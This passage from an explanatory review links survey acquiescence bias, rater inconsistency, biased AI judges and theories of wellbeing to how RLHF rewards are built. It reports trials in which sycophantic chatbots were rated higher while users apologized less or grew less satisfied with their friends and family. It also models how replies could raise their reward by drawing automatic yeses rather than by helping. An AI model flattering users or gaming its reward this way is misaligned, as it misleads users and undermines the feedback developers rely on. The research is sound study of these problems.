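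If acquiescence comes from politeness, the same people should agree on every topic. If it comes from deference, it should increase when the person asking seems more expert, and if it comes from saving effort, it should increase when a question is hard or the respondent is in a hurry. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence in China than in the United States, possibly because many of the conspiracies they asked about were American and unfamiliar to Chinese respondents. Paying people for correct answers didn't remove the bias. This counts against plain laziness, but not against the idea that people say yes when they don't know, since paying them doesn't give them knowledge they lack.

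The best recent evidence about effort came from the discovery of an error. Survey researchers had long found more acquiescence among people with less education, and Hill and Roberts at first reported the same. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, found that 14 of the 2,055 respondents in one survey had their education recorded as −3105, a code for "none of the above", which the analysis had treated as a quantity. Without those 14 people, the result reversed, and respondents with postgraduate degrees appeared to acquiesce most.

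Cruz and colleagues suspected that many of the respondents who reported postgraduate degrees didn't have them. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the original survey platform and 3,036 people from a higher-quality panel, whose operator has records they could use to check each person's stated education. The average gap between the two wordings was 14.7 points in the original data, 11.7 points in the repeat on the same platform, and 4.9 points in the higher-quality panel, where education made no difference. They conclude that inattentive and fraudulent respondents had produced the odd result about education. Attention checks reduced the problem on the original platform but didn't eliminate it.

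More than half of the acquiescence on that platform therefore seems to have come from people who weren't really trying. The remaining 5 points could have any of the three causes. The researchers also found little support for a version of the deference theory in which educated people half-remember an event and trust the researcher's wording. But an online form is a poor test of deference or politeness, because it has no interviewer to defer to or offend.

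### Questions with nothing to agree with

Survey designers can avoid the problem by using item-specific questions, whose answer options name the thing being measured. For example, a survey can ask people to rate their health from excellent to very bad, instead of asking whether they agree with the statement "My overall health is excellent".

This also makes answering simpler. *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, 2019) describes the extra steps that an agree/disagree question requires. Someone who thinks medical researchers work "pretty hard" to keep participants safe, and is asked whether they agree that researchers work "very hard", has to judge how far apart the two are, decide whether the gap amounts to disagreement, and then choose how strongly to disagree. An agree/disagree answer can also be ambiguous. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response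 Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) gives the example of a man who indignantly disagrees with "I like my wife" because he loves her.

The 2010 study by Saris and colleagues is the main evidence that item-specific questions work better. It used four experiments in the European Social Survey, a large survey that interviews random samples of people across Europe. Respondents answered questions about a topic in one format, then answered questions about the same topic about an hour later, which is long enough for most people to forget their first answers. For the second round, the researchers randomly divided respondents into groups, most of which received a different format.

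The researchers used the correlations between answers to estimate each question's reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that reflects people's opinions rather than how they use that type of answer scale. Quality is reliability times validity, so if a question has a quality of 0.8, 80% of the variation in its answers comes from the opinion it is meant to measure.

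| Topic | Countries | Quality of item-specific questions | Quality of agree/disagree questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.37–0.40 with "usually", 0.18–0.20 with "rarely" |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 (on a scale from "not at all true" to "very true") |
| Which immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

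The first row leaves out a question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients. That question's quality was poor in every format, probably because respondents didn't know the answer. On the effects of immigration, agree/disagree scales with 7 or 11 points did worse than the 5-point scale.

The differences are large, but acquiescence may not explain all of them. Saris and colleagues point out that people may also use an agree/disagree scale in their own consistent ways, for example by reading "strongly" as a measure of how sure they are. Either this or acquiescence would lower validity. In the experiment about jobs, validity was close to 1 in every format and the whole difference came from reliability, so something other than acquiescence, such as the extra mental steps, must have caused it.

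### The dissent

Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, doubt that replacing agree/disagree questions with item-specific ones improves the data. They used two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study, which asked about political efficacy (people's sense that they can influence politics) in both formats. The item-specific questions were no more reliable and predicted related attitudes no better, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce, where the new format should have helped most. Lelkes and Weiss conclude that either agree/disagree questions do little damage or item-specific questions don't prevent acquiescence.

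Other results are mixed too. Dykema and colleagues cite a study in Mexico and Colombia that reproduced the large European differences, and several others that found none. In their own test, they randomly gave 64 people either an agree/disagree or an item-specific version of a questionnaire about trust in medical researchers. The agree/disagree version was more reliable, but neither was more valid. People seemed to think harder about the item-specific questions, but on some of them they were more likely to pick the last option.

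Part of this disagreement is about what reliability shows. Somebody who agrees with everything is perfectly consistent, so acquiescence can make a questionnaire look more reliable. In the European data, the agree/disagree version of one immigration question had a reliability of 0.92 but a validity of only 0.55. The item-specific version had a reliability of 0.89 when respondents first answered it, so a test of reliability alone would have favoured the agree/disagree version, which was the worse question.

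The result about validity is harder to dismiss, and Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer had anticipated a reason for it in 2005. People may acquiesce mostly when they have no opinion. If an item-specific question removes the option of agreeing, they may choose an answer at random, which would replace bias with noise. This fits Lelkes and Weiss's second conclusion and suggests that item-specific questions help most when respondents know the answer but are inclined to agree.

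*Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the first conclusion holds in general. In 160 tests of agree/disagree scales for traits such as populism and sexism, acquiescence sometimes greatly distorted the relationship between two traits and could even reverse its direction. Its size varied between samples and traits, so a questionnaire on one topic, such as political efficacy, may well avoid the distortion. Many wellbeing questionnaires also ask people whether they agree with statements, so a developer who uses one doesn't necessarily avoid acquiescence.

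### Reversed items and their limits

Researchers who want to keep agree/disagree questions often balance them, wording half so that "agree" indicates more of the trait and half so that it indicates less. A yes-sayer's answers then cancel out. But this places every yes-sayer near the middle of the scale, and Saris and colleagues see no reason to believe they belong there. The 14% average in the rare-belief example depends on the same assumption.

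Negative statements are also harder to answer. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer describe an experiment from 1961 in which people judged statements about numbers, such as "6 is not an even number". They made errors on 35% of the statements containing "not" and on 2% of the others. In a study from 1918, people took an average of 1.7 seconds to answer a positively worded question, 3.4 seconds with one negative and 7.6 seconds with two. Similarly, in the European experiment on doctors, statements with "rarely" produced answers of about half the quality of those with "usually".

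Reversed items are therefore better for detecting acquiescence than for removing it. Cruz and colleagues prefer a format that the American National Election Study now uses, which shows a claim and its opposite and asks which is more likely to be true. Respondents can't simply agree, because they have to choose one.

### From survey answers to rewards

The comparisons used in most RLHF already resemble this format. A rater choosing between two replies has no statement to agree with, so acquiescence can't explain why the raters in the previous section preferred flattering replies. Acquiescence is more likely to affect answers to yes/no questions about a single reply, ratings of whether a reply meets some criterion, and agreement during a conversation, such as a "yes" when a chatbot asks "Does that make sense?"

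Suppose the reward for a reply is the share of users who say yes to "Did this help?". Let a be the share who say yes whatever is asked, and p the share of the other users whom the reply truly helps. If a is the same for every reply, the reward a + (1 − a)p still rises with p, so the ranking of replies is correct, but the differences between them shrink. With a = 0.2, replies that truly help 50% and 40% of the other users receive 0.60 and 0.52, a difference of 8 points instead of 10. The ideal result of training depends on reward divided by the penalty weight β, so this shrinkage has the same effect as raising β by a quarter. The system would move in the right direction, but less far from its starting behaviour.

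A share of yes-sayers that varies with the reply can reverse the ranking.

| Reply | Users who say yes regardless (a) | Others it helped (p) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 |

The second reply helped fewer of the people who answered on the merits, yet it scores higher, as it would for any a above 0.25. This is an inference from the model, not an experimental result, but the surveys make it plausible because the gaps Hill and Roberts measured varied so much from question to question.

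The three explanations suggest which replies might have a high a. Users may be reluctant to criticize a warm reply that seems to have taken effort, they may defer to a confident one, and they may not bother to check a long technical one. (Fear of the consequences of saying no is a separate problem.) Training on yes rates would reward any of these features. In the model, increasing a by one point raises the reward by 1 − p points, and increasing p by one point raises it by 1 − a. Whenever p is smaller than a, encouraging automatic yeses therefore raises the reward more than increasing helpfulness by the same amount, and the incentive to encourage them is strongest for the least helpful replies.

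A developer could check for acquiescence with reversed questions. A random half of users would see "Did this reply solve your problem?" and the other half would see "Is your problem still unsolved?". For the first reply in the table, 55% would say yes to each question, a total of 110%. For the second, 64% would say yes to the original question and 76% to the reversed one, a total of 140%. The excess over 100% gives a for each reply, and correcting for it restores the true order. Few individual replies get enough answers for this, so the developer would have to group replies by features such as length or tone. The correction also assumes that the yes-sayers resemble everybody else, which the survey evidence doesn't support.

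### What changing the question does to AI feedback

Research on AI feedback has come close to testing this inference. Studies have checked whether raters answer consistently and whether the wording of the task changes their preferences, but neither kind of study measures yes-saying itself.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly the same thing twice. The ratings came from PRISM, a public dataset of scored chatbot replies. In 20% of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to identical exchanges in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

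The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person had given clearly different scores to the same reply to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers with no opinion behind them, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. For example, one person scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Because these proportions cover only inconsistent ratings, they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. But under the effort-saving theory, raters without an opinion are the ones expected to acquiesce if a question allows it.

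Wording mattered in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. This figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, and some people may have seen real differences between the prompts in a pair.

Raters who were less consistent than the median also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, which is the finding closest to acquiescence. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes feedback more permissive, but random answers could have a similar effect. If careful raters place most prompts well above the middle of the scale, people who answer at random will pull the average down without being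 permissive. The researchers haven't shown that removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about wording by varying the question. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing points for each move and gaining them for coins and for reaching a goal. They then compared short clips of the vehicle's path. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?".

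A path can be better in one sense and worse in the other, for example when the vehicle picks up a coin but drives away from the goal. Asking about immediate outcomes moved people's choices towards the path with more points so far, by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making moved choices slightly in the intended direction, but the change wasn't significant. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers kept the question about decision-making but replaced the one about immediate outcomes with "Which path do you prefer to start with?". Neither question significantly moved choices in the intended direction, but the new one significantly moved them towards the path with better decision-making.

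Each group had only nine or ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects. Reward models trained on answers to the new questions still led to near-optimal play more often in the basic game. Training people to judge by a particular standard had a much clearer effect than rewording the question, at least when they practised and judged in the same game.

Raters' beliefs about a system can also affect their preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The researchers primed some participants to believe different things about the car's abilities, which significantly changed which driving they preferred.

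These results concern comparisons and numerical ratings, in which nobody can simply say yes. They still show that what a developer measures depends partly on the question. The same person may choose different replies when asked "Which reply do you prefer?" and "Which reply would leave you better off?", and a reward model will learn whichever answers it is trained on. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF should be treated as a form of survey design. After reading OpenAI's public documents since 2017, they conclude that current disclosure is too limited for outsiders to evaluate these design choices. Lambert likewise calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF.

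### AI raters that lean towards yes or no

Developers who use a language model as the rater avoid the effects of human politeness, but the wording of a question can still affect the answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models, including GPT-4o, share the human tendency to say yes whatever is asked. The models answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral format named both options. For example, it asked "What kind of clause is this?" and told the model to answer "Valid" or "Void". The other formats asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?".

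In English, the models chose the first option less often when the question named only that option, whereas people who acquiesce would choose it more often. Depending on the model, they answered "no" to this yes/no question 31% to 203% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral format. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The answers to the "disagree" question don't support this well. Answering "no" there means that the clause is valid, so it should be compared with choosing the first option in the neutral format. GPT-4o chose that option 2,129 times but said "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,476 times, and the gap was larger for the other four models. In English, then, the models were more likely to reject a claim when the question named it,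 whether rejecting it took a "no" or a "yes". This is closer to the reverse of acquiescence than to a habit of saying "no". Braun used only one prompt for each format, and all five models are now old.

Newer work finds that the direction of the bias depends on the model. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 short problems, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. If "yes" is correct for half the problems, a model that always answers "yes" gets 50%, which looks like guessing. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model by its accuracy on the "yes" problems or the "no" problems, whichever was lower, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance. Most leaned towards one answer, with some strongly biased towards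 "yes" and others towards "no".

The phrasing of a criterion can therefore affect how strict a developer's AI judge is. A judge that tends to answer "no" will be harsh if the criterion is "Is this reply honest?" and lenient if it is "Is this reply sycophantic?". As with people, this bias could change the ranking of replies only if it varied from reply to reply.

An AI judge is easier to check for acquiescence than a person, because the developer can put a question and its reverse to a fresh copy of the judge for every reply and discard contradictory verdicts. But a contradiction may mean that the judge misread the reversed question, rather than that it would have said yes to anything. Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions that meant the same thing but expressed the negative differently, for example with "incorrect" or "not correct".

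## Wellbeing: what it means, how it is measured and whether liked advice improves it

Carefully worded questions can show a developer more accurately what users think of a reply, but users who sincerely believe that a reply helped them may be wrong. A developer who wants to reward a system for leaving people better off has to decide what "better off" means and how to measure it, and people disagree about both.

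Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is good for a person in itself. Pleasure and friendship, the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, may make a life better directly. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out that wealth is valuable only as a means to something else. A system rewarded for increasing a means, such as users' savings, could do so without improving anybody's life.

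### Three theories and what each would reward

The philosopher Derek Parfit introduced the usual classification of theories of wellbeing in 1984, dividing them into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his definitions but proposes a broader classification.

According to hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one, judged only by how pleasant or unpleasant their experiences are. A hedonist would reward a system according to how people feel, added up over their whole lives.

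According to desire theories, the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils their desires. A parent who wants their children to be safe is better off if the children are safe, whatever the parent feels. On this view, the reward should depend on whether people get what they want rather than on whether they feel satisfied.

On objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* summarizes one such list, which includes pleasure, happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement and the development of abilities. A developer who followed it would need to measure each item and decide how to weigh them against each other, such as knowledge against friendship.

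Suppose somebody who has just moved to a new city chats with a companion app every evening and enjoys it. A hedonist counts all the enjoyment but subtracts any greater pleasure the person would have had from going out and meeting people. A desire theorist asks whether the person wants pleasant conversation, which the app provides, or friends, which it arguably doesn't. An objective list theorist gives the evenings some value because they are enjoyable, but thinks a life without friends lacks something good even if the person doesn't miss having them.

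The best-known argument against hedonism is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine stimulates a person's brain to produce any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and they believe the experiences are real. If only pleasant experience mattered, a life in the machine would be better than nearly any other, yet many people think it would be a bad way to live. A hedonist can reply that these people are worried the machine will break down, or are attached to the lives they already have. On this view, neither reaction shows that a life in the machine would be worse for them.

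The other two theories handle the case more easily. Under a desire theory, someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what they want by having the experience of writing one. Under an objective list theory, the machine is a poor life because someone in it has no real friends and achieves nothing. But a desire theory implies that the machine would be good for anybody who wanted only the experiences, so it gives little protection against a system that can change what people want. The weakness of objective lists is that a life can score highly even though the person living it neither enjoys nor wants anything in it.

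Butlin uses the machine to test possible goals for AI. A goal is suitable only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it, so developers should be wary of any goal that gives high scores to simulated experience or direct brain stimulation.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an athlete who is in intense discomfort during training but feels pride and joy at achieving a personal record. A system rewarded for the athlete's comfort during the session would tell them to stop. A hedonist can endorse the training only if the later pleasure outweighs the pain. A desire theorist can endorse it because the athlete wants the record more than comfort, and an objective list theorist can endorse it because the record is an achievement, even if the pleasure never makes up for the pain. Hedonists don't have to recommend rewarding comfort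 in the moment, so the example counts more against that practice than against hedonism.

### When wellbeing is getting what one wants

Desire theories hold that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. If so, approval looks like good evidence of wellbeing, since people usually approve of what they want. But people are often disappointed when they get what they want, so many desire theorists count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through.

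On this version, the gap between what people want and what is good for them narrows to the gap between what they want now and what they would want if they were better informed. In the invented example of users who are thinking of quitting their jobs, an informed-desire theorist would say that the choices they make a month later reflect their wellbeing better than the ones they make on the spot. The users make both sets of choices themselves, so a developer who trains on the later ones isn't imposing an outside standard on them.

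The gap stays wider on the other theories, because somebody with all the facts may still misjudge what will make them happy, and the goods on an objective list don't depend on wants at all. Even with informed desires, nobody can find out what a user would want if they knew everything relevant, so a developer has to settle for what people say once they know more.

People's present wants can also conflict. Anderson and colleagues mention smokers who enjoy smoking but dislike the habit and worry about their health. A smoker who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's excuse for one more cigarette is expressing one of these wants at the expense of another.

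### Measures and the theories behind them

Each common measure of wellbeing fits one theory better than the others, so a developer who chooses a questionnaire also favors one of the theories.

| Measure | What people are asked | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | How far they agree with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life" | Desire: people judge their lives by their own standards |
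| PERMA Profiler | 23 questions, mostly about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, on scales from 0 to 10 | Objective list |
| Repeated mood reports | How pleasant they feel at that moment, asked many times | Hedonism |
| Later regret | Whether they regret a decision or would make it again | Informed desire |

All four consist of answers to questions, so they share some of the problems of expressed agreement. The Satisfaction with Life Scale is the most exposed to acquiescence, because agreeing with any of its five statements indicates satisfaction. Each answer scores from 1 to 7, so somebody who ticks "agree" (6) every time gets 30 out of 35, even if they haven't thought about their life. Most PERMA questions ask how often or how much, so they give respondents fewer statements to agree with. But respondents can still exaggerate to seem cheerful, and they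 have to summarize weeks of experience from memory.

Mood reports rely less on memory, but they miss anything that hasn't happened yet. A person who feels relieved after a chatbot takes their side in a quarrel with a friend may lose the friendship a month later. Reports of regret can cover later events, but only if people learn something went wrong and connect it with the advice. The users in *Who's in Charge?* who had acted on false beliefs and still gave high ratings would presumably have reported no regret.

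Trials also use health questionnaires. In the World Health Organization's five-item index, people rate how much of the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm or rested. Short screening tests measure how often they felt depressed or anxious. Because the answers overlap, researchers often combine several questionnaires into one score using factor analysis, a statistical method that extracts what the answers have in common.

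Biased questionnaire answers are less of a problem in a randomized trial than in a reward. If researchers assign people to two chatbots at random, each group will have about the same share of people who tend to agree with any statement or want to seem cheerful, so these habits don't create a difference between the groups. Random assignment doesn't remove the bias if a chatbot changes how people answer, for example by making them grateful and therefore more generous in their ratings. A developer who used the same questionnaire as a reward would be training the system to change people's answers in this way.

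### Followed or liked, with no measurable benefit

Trials have only recently begun to record both what people think of an AI system and how they fare afterwards. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues assigned a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

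Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who received suggestions about hobbies. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake, with over 60% reporting that they had followed advice an automated grader classed as high-stakes.

The advice had no detectable lasting effect on wellbeing, which the researchers measured with a combined score from ten questionnaires. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly worse than the control group, by 0.09. By the follow-up, the gap had narrowed to 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, with no sign that the type of conversation mattered.

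This trial also gives a reason for caution about training on later judgements. At the follow-up, the researchers asked "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't, and their measured wellbeing had improved more. The same was true of people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies, so the higher ratings may reflect the sort of person who acts on suggestions, or who wants to please researchers, more than the quality of the advice. A developer without the hobby group's data might conclude that the advice worked.

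This result is a lack of effect compared with another pleasant conversation with the same chatbot. It doesn't show that ratings and wellbeing moved in opposite directions. The trial had no group without a conversation, so it can't show whether talking to GPT-4o is better than nothing. One 20-minute conversation is also small compared with everything else that happens in three weeks.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested a much larger dose of conversation. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot, Meta's Llama 3.1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user by using a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a trait. The five versions ranged from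 cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first six rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the health scores are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary.

| Measure | Difference for relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
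| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, general wellbeing) | 0.00 SD (interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness, social connections) | +0.04 SD (interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

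People liked the warmer chatbots more and felt better after talking to them, but a month of these conversations left their health no better or worse than a month with the colder ones. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small effect on emotional health, so this is good evidence of little or no difference.

Approval also changed over time. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the relationship-seeking versions had become less appealing and the others more so. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will later approve of such behaviour. A developer could correct that particular error by collecting ratings over a longer period, without measuring wellbeing.

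The trial also looked for dependence, which the researchers describe as wanting something more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, whose sadness at parting rose over the month while their liking fell. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because sadness rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about personal matters instead of politics, it was one more for every 11.

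### Better ratings, worse judgement

In the trials described so far, people followed or liked something that did them no measurable good. In other experiments, the version people rated higher also led to a worse result on an outcome that matters. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three of these experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict based on a real Reddit post whose author other users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past in an eight-round chat with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done.

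The table gives the effect of affirmation compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
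| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants rated the quality of the affirming replies 9–15% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the same source. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A reward based on these ratings would favour the replies that made people less likely to apologize or admit fault.

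The second experiment also showed that ratings can change without any change in influence. All the replies came from an AI system, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants rated the replies higher and trusted them more, but the replies affected their judgement of the conflict in the same way as other participants'. People who distrusted the AI's advice were influenced by it just as much.

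How bad the outcome was depends partly on the theory of wellbeing. Someone who doesn't apologize may lose a friend, which is bad for them on any objective list that includes friendship. On a hedonist theory, how bad this is depends on how they feel in the following months. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, not wellbeing. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been correct to feel they were in the right.

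Because the study compared affirmation with disapproval, part of the difference may come from the effect of criticism rather than sycophancy. The researchers didn't include a neutral reply because participants in their preliminary work often took neutrality as approval.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. In their main trial, they assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. For the neutral version, the model wrote a reply, and a second pass removed any validating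 language.

People who used the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood. At the end they spent no less time with others, but they were less satisfied with those interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference, 0.20 standard deviations, is small by convention.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends and family. Participants in the neutral group rated the people in their lives 0.56 points higher than the chatbot on how understood they felt. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers tested whether sycophantic chatbots turn users against the people they discuss. A single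 sycophantic conversation didn't make participants blame the other person more.

Of the trials here, this one comes closest to showing that approval and wellbeing move in opposite directions, because the same people rated the chatbot more highly and were less satisfied with their social lives. The evidence for lower satisfaction is modest, however. The researchers had registered it in advance as an exploratory measure, and three of their four main outcomes showed no significant effect, including how understood people felt by others. On the fourth, people in the sycophantic group came significantly closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family. Although people felt better straight after sycophantic conversations, their emotional wellbeing over the three weeks didn't differ significantly between the three chatbots. A hedonist would therefore see no harm in these data,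 but someone who counts friendship itself as part of wellbeing would see a small one.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which they would most want to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer relying on this comparison would therefore have chosen the version that lowered social satisfaction in the longer trial.

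### Closeness without regret

Familiarity alone can raise a chatbot's ratings. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, one had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and one had no information about the user. Whichever version they used, participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful with each session, and personalization made no significant difference to either trend.

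It made no significant difference to regret either, which the researchers measured by asking participants about the information they had shared and the decisions they had made during the study. This is another null result, and five days is a short time to come to regret advice about a relationship.

One possible harm is that participants became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice if their chatbot had a memory or no personal information, but not if it had the questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a stored profile seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. The evidence for this difference is mixed. Participants with the profile version were significantly more comfortable asking experts than those whose chatbot had no personal information, but the difference for friends fell just short of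 significance. All participants used a chatbot, so the study can't show that the chatbots caused the decline.

### Where people did benefit

Other studies have found that AI systems can improve people's wellbeing. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on long-term use and reports that AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness, and improve several other aspects of psychological wellbeing, for people who already have a moderate social network. Practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot can also make people more confident when they have it for real. The review also describes dependence and withdrawal from other people, and argues that developers rely too much on immediate satisfaction, so its authors had no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits.

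These findings are consistent with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found no effect on loneliness. Both groups in that trial talked to a chatbot for a month, and it tested whether a warmer chatbot was better. A lonely person could gain from having any chatbot to talk to even if warmth adds nothing. Most of the trials in this section also compare one style of AI with another, so they are better evidence about which behaviour to reward than about whether people should use chatbots.

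Some of the trials that found no overall benefit did find small gains for particular groups. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, people whose chatbot had some information about them scored slightly higher on combined wellbeing at follow-up than people whose chatbot had none, by 0.05, but they did no better than people who had talked about hobbies. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people who had discussed UK policy gained most. After a month, their emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations better than that of similar people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while people who had discussed emotional matters showed no such improvement. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. But people had initially liked the emotional conversations more, so early ratings would have favoured the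 topic that turned out to help them less.

Chatbots built to improve wellbeing may do better than general-purpose ones. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) cites an early finding that structured conversations with a chatbot produced short-term gains, but the original study measured these gains only once, in a laboratory.

A developer could also ask knowledgeable people to predict which advice will help. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took requests for help from a Reddit community about self-discipline and showed human and AI replies to teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice, who didn't know where each reply came from. These judges ranked replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit instead of overall effectiveness. The judges weren't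 receiving the advice themselves, which counts against the idea that AI advice is good only at pleasing people. But they were still predicting what would help. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which also used GPT-4o, three-quarters of people followed its advice and were no better off a few weeks later than people who had chatted about their hobbies.

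## Training on later outcomes and on physical signs of feeling

Expert predictions, like users' immediate ratings, come before anyone knows how the advice turned out. A developer can bring the reward closer to the outcome by simulating what happens next, asking users again later, or recording physical signs of feeling such as smiles and heart rate, but each method adds its own errors to the reward.

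### Showing the evaluator what happened next

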